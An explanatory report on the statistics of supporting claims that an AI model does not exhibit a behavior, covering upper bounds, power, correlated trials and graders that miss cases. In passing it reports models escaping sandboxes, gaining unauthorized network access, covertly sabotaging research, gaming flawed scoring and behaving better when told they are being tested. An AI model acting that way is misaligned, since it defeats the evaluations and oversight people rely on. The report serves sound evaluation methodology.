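# Supporting claims that a model does not exhibit a behavior

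## What it means to claim that a behavior is absent

People who build or test AI models often want to claim that a model does not do something, such as invent sources or lie to its users. Their evidence is usually a set of tests in which nobody found a case of the behavior. Researchers in medicine and biology have long dealt with such evidence, and statisticians have worked out fairly exactly what it can support. That depends on the number of tests, how the testers chose them, whether anyone would have noticed a case, and what the claim means.

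In this report, a behavior is a defined kind of output or action that a grader (a person, a program or another model) can mark as present or absent. A trial is one run of the model on one input, graded for the behavior. A non-detection is a set of trials in which the grader never marked the behavior as present.

Suppose a company worries that its customer-service model may promise refunds the company does not offer. Testers write 1,000 customer messages, run the model once on each, and pass the replies to a grader, who finds no false promises. Someone then writes in the draft release notes, "The model does not do this."

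### Four readings of the sentence

The sentence could mean only that the testers saw no false promises in 1,000 runs, with no prediction about the next run. It could mean that the rate of false promises for a stated kind of message is below a stated bound, such as 0.3%. It could mean that the rate is no higher than that of a reference, such as the previous model or the company's human staff. Or it could mean that the model cannot make a false promise, or has no disposition to make one in any circumstances. A customer who reads "does not do this" may well take it in this last and strongest sense.

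Published safety documents mix different kinds of claims about absence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, reports that automated monitoring of the company's internal use "did not surface any instance" of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), which means only that none was observed. It also reports that the model tried to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions, which is an observed rate, not a statistical upper bound. Finally, it makes a comparative claim that Mythos 5.1 tries to reach resources outside its sandbox (the closed environment in which it runs) about as often as the earlier Claude Opus 5.

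Trials can directly support a record, a bound or a comparison. They cannot show that a model is incapable of a behavior, because any finite number of trials would probably miss a behavior that is rare enough. A model that makes a false promise once in 10,000 messages has about a 90% chance of making none in 1,000 runs. One of Anthropic's testing partners found that Fable 5.1 had exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model had done the same thing on the same evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that some behaviors are too rare to characterize well with any feasible number of investigations, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioral tests.

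A disposition may also depend on circumstances that the trials never included. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested a later Anthropic model in programming environments that offer an easy way to cheat. The model cheated at a rate near zero in almost all of them, but it then cheated on an ordinary benchmark task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. It did much of the work outside the part of the program that the scoring measured. peralice describes the work as tentative, the product of a couple of days. Still, one such case is enough to refute the claim that the model is never disposed to cheat, no matter how many environments it had completed without cheating.

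Evidence that a model cannot do something has to come from outside the test runs, usually from how the system is built. For example, a model with no connection to the payment system cannot issue a refund. Establishing this doesn't require 1,000 runs, but someone does need to check that the connection is absent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access, but did because of a misconfiguration.

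### What a complete claim contains

A complete claim that a behavior is absent states the behavior, how the grader recognizes it, the target population, the bound or margin, and the confidence level. Saying only that "the model does not do this" leaves out nearly everything a reader needs to check the claim.

A claim that a behavior is absent needs a definition of the behavior tight enough that two graders would mostly agree. If a grader doesn't count "we will look into a refund for you" as a promise but an angry customer does, the two are measuring different rates. The claim also needs a description of the search. Anthropic first found three of its four incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, chosen with an automated search for tests that might have had internet access. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident. The company then widened the pool to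 about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, and Anthropic found no further cases of similar or worse severity. "We found no others" is a much stronger statement after the second scan than it would have been after the first, and readers can know this only because the company described both.

The target population is the set of situations that the claim is about, such as next month's customer messages. Testers seldom sample from it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain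 because the test contains only a selection of those questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's overview of the publication, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Even generalized accuracy applies only to questions *similar* to those in the test. In the refund test, the testers wrote the messages, so the results extend at best to the sort of message that testers write. Real customers may be angrier, vaguer or more persistent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), a paper on assembling safety evidence for AI agents, says that a result on a test suite contributes nothing to an estimate of risk in deployment unless it comes with an argument for generalization. That seems right, and the argument could be simple. For example, testers could draw the test messages at random from last month's real ones and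 give a reason to expect next month's to be similar.

The third part is a number, which is an upper bound for a claim about a rate and a margin for a comparison. The margin is the largest difference that the tester would still treat as negligible. Without a margin, a claim such as "no worse than the old model" can't be checked.

Finally, the confidence level indicates how often the method behind the bound would be wrong, which is easy to neglect when a developer lists several absent behaviors at once. Suppose ten behaviors each have an upper bound of 0.3% at 95% confidence. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* shows that such bounds add, so the chance that a run shows at least one of the ten behaviors is at most 3%. The chances of error also add, so the guaranteed confidence in that combined figure is only 50%.

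### From trials to a rate

All these claims concern one unknown number, the underlying rate *p*, which is the probability that a trial drawn from a stated population shows the behavior. If false promises occur in 1% of customer conversations, *p* is 0.01. Testers cannot observe *p* directly, so they infer it from the cases they observe in trials.

The simplest calculation assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for any other. A thousand light rewordings of twenty messages would not be independent trials. If the behavior occurs at a rate *p*, the chance that one trial shows no case is 1 − *p*. With independence, the chance that two trials show none is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and the chance that *n* trials show none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 1%, two trials both show no case 98.01% of the time. This formula is the zero-case term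 of the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of cases.

| Underlying rate | Chance of no cases in 100 trials | Chance of no cases in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | effectively zero |
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

A confidence level turns these chances into an upper bound on the rate. If the true rate were 0.3%, 1,000 clean trials would happen just under 5% of the time, and at any higher rate they would be rarer still. Ruling out every rate that makes the result this improbable leaves an upper bound of about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, gives the same figure. At 99% confidence, the same 1,000 trials give a looser bound of about 0.46%. The 95% means that over many repeated tests, bounds computed this way would lie above the true rate at least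 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model's rate is under 0.3%, a claim that would also require some view of the rate from before the test.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Researchers usually compare models using a significance test. The test starts from a null hypothesis, normally that the two rates are equal, and computes a P value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. (The P value is unrelated to the rate *p*.) By convention, researchers call a result significant when the P value is below 0.05.

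Suppose the old customer-service model made no false promises in 100 trials and the new one made five in 100. The best estimate is that the rate rose from zero to 5%. But Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a P value of 0.059, so the difference is "not significant", and a careless author could wrongly write that the update had no effect on false promises.

The test in this example has low statistical power, which is the probability of a significant result when a difference of a given size really exists. The new model would need at least six cases of the behavior for the difference to be significant. If its true rate is 5% and the old model's is zero, that happens in only 38% of such experiments, so the test would miss a real and perhaps serious change more often than not.

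In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a classic note in the *British Medical Journal*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling clinical trials "negative" when they found no significant difference. One of their examples compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators had reportedly calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. The trial therefore had a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they were looking for was real. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

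Such mistakes made doctors slow to recognize the value of streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, after heart attacks. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given to these patients. Only five trials reached statistical significance on their own, so most looked like failures, but the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears "there is no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether there is any information at all, and then to look for an estimate with its confidence interval rather than a P value alone.

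Inferring equality from a non-significant result is often wrong, as *Statistical significance and its critics* points out, because a test may have little chance of reaching significance even when meaningful effects exist. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* adds that a difference of exactly zero is rare in nature, so a larger sample would very likely have made the "absent" effect significant. Two AI models, too, will presumably seldom have identical rates of any behavior. A developer can instead hope to show that the difference is smaller than some margin, using two one-sided tests (TOST).

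AI evaluations often have this problem because their counts are so small. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, recorded 6 failures of a minimum safety standard in 72 cases under one set-up and 1 in 72 under the plain model. The P value was 0.116, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points. That interval is too wide to show either that the set-up harms safety or that it is harmless, and the paper claims neither.

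Anthropic's system card makes a slightly looser claim. Attackers who hid instructions in on-screen material got Fable 5.1 to follow them in 2 of 2,800 attempts, compared with 5 for Opus 5. Anthropic calls the models comparable because noise could explain the gap. It could, but if the attempts are independent, the data are also compatible with Fable 5.1 being anywhere from 0.1 percentage points worse to about 0.35 points better. Whether that range counts as comparable depends on how large a difference matters, which can't be determined from the P value.

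### When seeing nothing is evidence

As a general rule, though, Altman and Bland's title, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", is too strong. Looking into a garage and seeing no car is excellent evidence that there is no car, but poor evidence that there are no spiders. Failing to detect a behavior is evidence against it to the extent that a case would probably have been found if the behavior were common.

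Among the tools that Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends to biologists for arguing in favor of absence is the likelihood ratio, which measures this directly. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Take 100 independent trials with no cases, and compare an underlying rate of 0.1% with one of 5%:

- At 0.1%, the chance of no cases is 0.999^100, or about 0.905.
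- At 5%, it is 0.95^100, or about 0.0059.

A clean result in 100 trials is about 153 times as probable if the behavior's rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 5%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But a clean result is certain if the rate is zero and has a probability of 0.905 if the rate is 0.1%, so the ratio between those two is only about 1.1. The same 100 trials therefore provide very little evidence about whether the behavior happens once in a thousand runs or never.

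These ratios assume that the grader detects every case. If it misses half of them, a true rate of 5% appears as 2.5%, and the ratio of 153 drops to about 12.

They also assume that the model acts in the test as it would elsewhere. In one of the environments that peralice used, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. With one added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, it did so in 7%. Twenty clean runs in a row would occur about once in 4,000 attempts at the 34% rate, but nearly one time in four at the 7% rate. A tester who left that line in the prompt and saw twenty clean runs could easily conclude that the shortcut was no great concern, even though the model took it a third of the time without the line.

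## Independent trials with no cases: upper bounds on the rate

If a behavior occurs at rate *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If there are no cases, the upper confidence bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which this chance equals α, the error the tester will accept. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The true bound would be higher than the figures below if the trials resembled each other or the grader missed cases.

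### The exact bound and the rule of three

Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = α and taking the *n*th root gives 1 − *p* = α^(1/*n*), so the upper bound on *p* is 1 − α^(1/*n*). For 20 trials with no cases and α = 0.05, the 20th root of 0.05 is about 0.861, so the bound is 13.9%.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln α. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is approximately −ln α / *n*. Since ln 0.05 is −2.996, the bound at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, which is the rule of three. The same steps give 2.3/*n* at 90% confidence and 4.6/*n* at 99%. The rule of three is always slightly above the exact bound, so it is conservative.

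| Clean trials | Rule of three | Exact 95% bound | Exact 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 20.6% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 4.50% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% | 0.459% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.0300% | 0.0460% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.000300% | 0.000461% |

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule of three to doctors in a 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also credit a 1981 note by Louis and retell an example from the 1983 article. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent (a substance that makes tissues show up on a scan) that caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent described 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction. The rule of three gives an upper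 bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had the reaction. It would take 1,996 patients without a reaction to show at 95% confidence that the new agent's risk was lower.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) restated the rule for surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for the new keyhole operations. They took published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds for these series ranged from 0.4% to 12%. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call such an operation the method of choice based on a single study. They also warned against concluding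 that an operation is more dangerous because a small series gives it a higher upper bound.

### What "95% confident" means here

A 95% upper bound is guaranteed to be correct in at least 95% of all tests, including those that find cases, but it can be wrong far more often among tests that find none. If a company's models all make false promises at a rate of 0.5% and each model gets 1,000 trials, about one test in 150 will find no cases by chance. Each of those tests will give a bound of 0.3%, which is wrong. The method still meets its guarantee because about 96% of the tests find two or more cases, which gives bounds above 0.5%.

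An upper bound on the rate does not predict that further trials will be clean. A run of 1,000 clean trials only just fails to rule out a rate of 0.3%, and at that rate the next 1,000 trials would contain three cases on average. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that an audit with no false alarms does not predict that a tool for flagging AI-written text will make no errors.

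The upper limit on the rate depends on the confidence level. After 20 trials with no cases, it is 13.9% at 95% confidence and 20.6% at 99%, and any rate below 100% could have produced this result. So Eypasch and colleagues are a little too reassuring when they describe the limit as a good estimate of the worst case compatible with the data.

### Why the same zero has several bounds

For 0 cases in 20 trials, statistical software often reports a 95% interval that ends at 16.8%, not 13.9%. Such an interval usually comes from the method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which uses exact binomial probabilities but splits the 5% error between two ends, allowing a 2.5% chance that the true rate lies above the interval and a 2.5% chance that it lies below. With no cases, the interval starts at zero, so no rate can lie below it and the 2.5% allowed for that end goes unused. The upper end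 is 1 − 0.025^(1/20), or 16.8%, and as GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* points out, the interval gives 97.5% confidence.

A tester who only wants a ceiling can put the whole 5% error probability on the upper side and report 13.9%, if they chose to do this before seeing the data. This choice changes how many cases a test needs. Bland's *Detecting a single event* uses two-sided limits and recommends 350 clean cases to be fairly sure that a rate is below 1%. (The exact number is 368, but Bland's table rounds to two digits.) The one-sided bound needs 299 cases.

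The Wilson interval (1927) approximates the binomial distribution with a normal distribution. For zero cases its upper end simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. With 20 trials this is 3.84/23.84, or 16.1%, which is lower than the two-sided Clopper-Pearson figure. With 100 trials the Wilson figure is higher (3.70% against 3.62%).

Statisticians disagree about which interval to prefer. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend Wilson's interval for small samples because its coverage (the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate) averages close to 95%. They call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user needs at least 95% coverage at every possible rate. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) calculates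 how much longer exact intervals are and how many extra observations they need.

For a ceiling on a harmful behavior, the strict guarantee seems worth having, and with zero cases the one-sided exact bound is no higher than that guarantee requires. A model with a rate of 13.9% would show no cases in 20 trials exactly 5% of the time. A one-sided Wilson bound would be 11.9%, and a model with that rate would show no cases in 20 trials 8% of the time.

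The usual textbook interval, the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is useless when there are no cases. The observed proportion and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero, even after a single trial.

### Ten models with no covert sabotage

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 leading models in a simulated AI research project, with 20 runs per model. Another language model judged each run for covert sabotage, in which the tested model secretly interferes with the work while presenting it as legitimate. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 11 of its 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models did it in none of their 200 runs.

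For each of those ten models alone, 0 cases in 20 runs gives an upper bound of 13.9%. Kimi K2.6 had one case, which gives a one-sided upper bound of 21.6%, so the data barely separate it from the models with none. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs are too few to rank models by rate.

Pooling the ten models gives 0 cases in 200 trials and an upper bound of 1.5% on their average rate. If one model had a rate of 13.9% and the other nine had rates of zero, the average would be 1.39%, still under the bound. The pooled figure is therefore not useful for choosing a single model to deploy.

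A reader may instead want a separate bound for each of the ten models, with 95% confidence that all ten are correct. Because the chances of error add up, the Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% error by ten, which leaves 0.5% for each model. Each bound becomes 1 − 0.005^(1/20), or about 23%.

The 1.5% bound would be sound if someone had named the ten models before the runs, but strictly speaking it is too low, because the results determined which models are in the group. Suppose all 12 models had a true rate of 5%. About four of them would show no cases in 20 runs by luck. Pooling those four would give 0 of 80 and a bound of 3.7%, lower than the true rate of every model in the pool. The separate bounds change little when corrected for all 12 models instead of just ten, rising from 23.3% to 24.0%.

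These figures all concern one scenario, which the researchers found by searching for failures and adjusting the set-up against some of the models.

### Many behaviors at once

Developers more often have one model and a list of behaviors. Summing the separate bounds for those behaviors lowers the guaranteed confidence in the total. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises a related objection to the rule of three, that combining several of its bounds gives a result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level. Ten rates, for example, are unlikely to all be as high as their upper bounds.

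A tester can do much better by grading every run for all ten behaviors and treating "any of the ten" as one behavior. If none of 1,000 runs shows any of them, the combined rate is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. Each behavior's rate is at most the combined rate, so the 0.3% bound holds for all ten at once without a correction.

This works only when the same runs test for every behavior. Tests for false promises and for leaked passwords may need different prompts, and then the tester has to divide the allowed error between them. *agent-risk* (2026), on assessing changes to AI agents, does this for a pair of Clopper-Pearson limits by giving each limit half of the error, so that both hold at once. The bound for each behavior rises slowly with the number of behaviors, from 3/*n* for one to about 5.3/*n* for ten and 7.6/*n* for a hundred.

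Evaluators can also bound the rates of behaviors that nobody listed in advance. Suppose a grader sorts each run into exactly one category and adds a new category when no existing one fits. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives intervals for the probability of the most common category that has not yet appeared.

Such a bound is possible because at most 1/*q* categories can have a rate of *q* or more. Each of these has at most a (1 − *q*)^*n* chance of staying unseen through *n* runs, so the chance that any of them stays unseen is at most (1 − *q*)^*n*/*q*. With 1,000 runs, this limit falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.8%. So, with 95% confidence, every category that has not appeared has a rate below about 0.8%, however many such categories there are.

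### Choosing the number of trials in advance

The number of trials should depend on the rate that needs to be ruled out. If a company receives 100,000 customer messages a month and could correct at most 100 false promises in that time, it needs to rule out rates above 0.1%. To rule out rates above *p* with confidence 1 − α, the number of trials required, all without a case, is ln α divided by ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

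| Bound to get below | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

By the same calculation, a tester who runs 299 trials has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case if the rate is 1%. Bland uses this method to plan sample sizes and finds that a 90% chance of seeing an event with a 1% rate requires about 229 observations.

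Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to public benchmarks for AI safety. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 adversarial prompts, so a test that finds no harmful answers bounds their rate at 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true rate of 1% would have a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful answers, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, too few to get a bound below 0.1%. Kaur argues that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones, and that a laboratory that observes no harmful outputs should publish the bound instead of reporting that it observed none.

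A tolerance fixed beforehand also lets readers judge whether the test was demanding enough. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, set a tolerance of 20% for how often its evaluator could accept a false signal. The evaluator accepted no false signals for 20 components, which gave an upper bound of 13.9% on that rate. Because the bound was below the tolerance, the paper declared safety confirmed, while stating that this did not mean the evaluator has no false positives. Readers can see that a 20% tolerance would be far too loose for most behaviors that worry developers.

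A test that requires zero cases will often fail good models. A model with a rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of showing at least one case in 299 trials, even though its rate is a tenth of the 1% limit. To reduce this risk, the tester can plan from the start to run more trials and allow a few cases. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is also below 1% with at most one case in 473 trials or at most two in 628, and the same model would pass those tests 92% and 97% of the time, respectively.

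*CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying systems trained by reinforcement learning, plans its tests in a similar way. Showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes about 45 episodes with no failures. The required number of episodes grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches that limit.

### Stopping rules, dropped runs and retests

All these calculations assume that the tester chose the number of trials and the rules for counting them without regard to the outcomes. Mandap and colleagues fix the size of an audit before anyone sees a result, and note that a stopping rule that depends on outcomes needs a sequential method. Kaur wants laboratories to register the harm categories, the rates they aim to detect and the decision criteria before they decide whether to deploy.

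Stopping early for lack of money does not invalidate the bound. A tester who planned 1,000 trials but could afford only 600, all clean, can report 0 of 600 and a bound of 0.5%. But extending a test because of a bad result raises the chance of error. Suppose a tester wants a bound below 1% and runs 299 trials, which must all be clean. If a case turns up, the tester extends the test to 473 trials and allows one case in total, and if that fails, to 628 trials and allows two. Each plan is valid alone, but used in succession they give a model with a rate of exactly 1% a 9.3% chance of passing, instead of 5%. A valid version would divide the 5% equally among the three checks in advance, and the first check would then need 408 clean trials.

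Restarting the count after each case is much worse. A model with a rate of 1% will eventually produce 299 trials in a row without a case, after about 1,900 trials on average. If the tester reports only the final streak, any model with a rate below 100% can pass.

Discarded runs can cause the same problem less visibly. Testers often have good reasons to discard a run, such as a crashed tool or a reply cut off halfway. But if the behavior itself makes a run look odd, the cases will be among the discarded runs. Suppose a tester discards 40 of 1,000 runs and finds no cases in the other 960. The upper bound is about 0.3% if the discarded runs are ignored, and about 5.2% if all 40 are counted as cases. The correct bound is probably much nearer 0.3%, but the tester can find out only by grading the discarded runs, or by writing the exclusion rule beforehand and applying it without looking at what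 the model did.

The most tempting mistake is to count clean trials from before a repair. Suppose the customer-service model makes a false promise on trial 700, the company rewrites its instructions, and the remaining 300 trials are clean. The company cannot claim 999 clean trials, because the first 700 tested a different system. The repaired system has 300 clean trials, which give an upper bound of 1%. If the company could show that the repair can only lower the rate, the bound from the first 700 trials would also apply to the repaired system. That bound is 0.68%, because those trials include one failure. But repairs can introduce new faults, so the company would need to justify that assumption.

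Retesting after each of several repairs raises the chance that a model passes by luck. If the repairs accomplish nothing and the rate stays at 1%, each new set of 299 trials has a 5% chance of showing no cases, and the chance that at least one set in ten rounds shows none is 40%. To keep the overall error to 5% across ten planned rounds, a pass would require 528 trials with no cases in a single round. Each round should also use new messages, since a repair aimed at the old ones may fix little else.

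## Trials that resemble each other and graders that miss cases

The upper bounds so far assume that trials are independent and that the grader catches every case. Real tests often break both assumptions.

### Repeated runs of the same prompts

Suppose the testers write 50 customer messages and run the model 20 times on each. The replies to each message vary because the model chooses its words partly at random. None of the 1,000 replies contains a false promise, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3%, but the testers have seen how the model handles only 50 situations.

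The value of repeating a prompt depends on how similar its results are from one trial to the next. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. When ρ is 0, results for the same prompt are no more alike than results for different prompts, and when ρ is 1, every reply to a given prompt has the same result.

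*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) explains the standard correction, which veterinary researchers need because their animals are grouped in herds. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect, 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number of trials in each group. With 20 runs per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,000 replies therefore count as about 95 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 3%.

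| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 513 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 149 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 0.77 | 15.6 | 64 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 5.8% |

A simple case shows where the 3% comes from. Suppose a few "bad" prompts trigger false promises half the time and the rest never do, which makes ρ about 0.5. Twenty runs would almost certainly expose a bad prompt, so a clean result means that none of the 50 was bad. By the exact bound, up to 5.8% of prompts in the population could still be bad, and half the replies to those would contain a false promise, which gives 2.9%. The design effect is an approximation, and here it is conservative. If the triggering probabilities varied more smoothly across prompts (following a beta distribution) with the same ρ, the bound would be about 1.7%.

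If each prompt either always or never triggers the behavior, the 19 extra runs on each prompt add no information and only 50 trials count. The resulting bound of 5.8% is valid for any value of ρ, because the first run on each prompt alone gives 50 independent trials. This requires the 50 prompts to be independent draws from the target population. If the testers made them by rewording ten scenarios, the safe count is ten and the bound is 26%.

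Testers cannot estimate the correlation ρ from a test that found no cases, because ρ is a ratio of variances and 1,000 identical results have no variance. They have to take it from another source, such as an earlier model that did make false promises or a related behavior that is common enough to measure. Stevenson warns that the correlation for the same outcome differs from one setting to another, so a borrowed value is partly a guess. Without a good source for ρ, the safest choice is to count prompts rather than individual results.

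None of this matters if the claim covers only the 50 prompts. The bound of 0.3% on their average rate holds however the rates vary between prompts, because for a given average, a clean result is most likely when all 50 have the same rate. Keller and colleagues draw the same distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

Running the same prompt more times reduces only the uncertainty from run-to-run variation, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows for a test with 200 prompts and eight responses to each. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends using as many different questions as possible for a fixed total number of runs. In one of its examples, 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 runs each. In the refund test, 1,000 different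 messages with one run each would support the full 0.3%.

### What repeated-sampling studies have measured

Mustahsan and colleagues ran AI agents on two sets of research and reasoning questions, usually 64 times per question. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. Stevenson gives typical values of 0 to 0.05 for non-communicable diseases and calls values above 0.4 uncommon, so repeated runs of a model seem to resemble each other much more than animals in a herd do. Correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 would put the upper bound in the 50-prompt test between 2.0% and 4.6%. But Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations for correct answers, and those for a harmful behavior could be quite different.

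Refusals vary in a similar way. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, with 20 runs per request at several settings of randomness. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the requests got the same decision (refuse, partly comply or comply) in every run. The others got at least two different decisions, so a single run could easily mislead. For one model, the most common decision came up in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs on 89% of the copyright requests, but in at least 16 runs on all 15 self-harm requests. A single value of ρ for a whole test can hide differences like these. Some of the variation came from the model that graded the replies.

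Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sampled 90 prompts up to 100 times each on four models. For every model, fewer prompts had no observed failures after 100 samples than after three. Two models with nearly equal scores on the short test, 0.989 and 0.978, had failure rates of 7.8% and 19.5% on the long one. The extra samples alone probably don't explain that gap, because sampling the same prompts more often will expose more of the prompts that sometimes fail but should not change the average failure rate much. Differences in scoring are a likelier cause.

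Broadwater assumes that trials are independent as a convenient approximation, and warns that this may understate the uncertainty. One avoidable source of dependence is a system that returns stored copies of earlier replies. Broadwater checked for this in a shorter companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), and found 100 distinct samples for every combination of prompt and setting.

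### Why a very long clean run can lower confidence

If an assessor doubts that tests are independent, more clean tests can eventually lower the confidence that the assessor can justify. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, modeled software in which one failure may make the next more likely. They calculated the least confidence that an assessor could justify after a run of clean tests, given a few stated prior beliefs. In one example, the assessor starts out 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants assurance that it is at most 1 in 10,000. Every clean test raises this minimum confidence if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, but if the assessor gives any weight to positive correlation, it rises for a while and then falls.

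A very long clean run is hard to explain by reliability alone. If software fails on average once in 100,000 tests, and the tests are independent, it has only about a 0.005% chance of passing a million in a row. Less reliable software whose tests all come out the same way is almost as likely to pass a million tests as to pass one. Salako and Zhao suggest that after such a run, the tests might be too easy or the checker might be missing failures.

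Software that may have no faults is an exception, because confidence in it never falls, though it levels off short of certainty. If an assessor starts with 70% confidence in perfection and 10% in positive correlation, Salako and Zhao's formula gives a ceiling of 87.5%. They do not extend the exception to self-driving cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning, and language models don't seem to be better candidates. They also find that an assessor can eventually have more confidence in a system with a few isolated failures than in one with none.

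These are worst-case figures, and 1,000 clean trials is far fewer than a million. Still, after enough clean trials, it is probably more useful to check whether the prompts are hard enough and the grader works than to run more similar trials.

### Graders that miss cases

Suppose the behavior occurs in a trial with probability *p*, and the grader flags a real case with probability *s*, its sensitivity. Each trial then produces a recorded case with probability *sp*, and the chance of recording none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *sp*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* on *sp*, and so about 3/(*sn*) on *p*. After 1,000 trials with no recorded cases, the bound on *p* is about 0.33% if *s* is 0.9 and 0.6% if *s* is 0.5. A tester with the weaker grader would need about 2,000 such trials to lower the bound to 0.3%.

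False alarms do not raise this bound. A grader that sometimes flags innocent replies is less likely to flag none, so a count of zero from it is, if anything, slightly stronger evidence.

A grader's sensitivity can be close to zero without anyone noticing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The fault was mostly in how the developers had connected the grading model to the check. In a set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check ignored those notes and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule. Because the check caught none of the 23 defects, its sensitivity could be zero, so the 100 passes put no limit on the defect rate.

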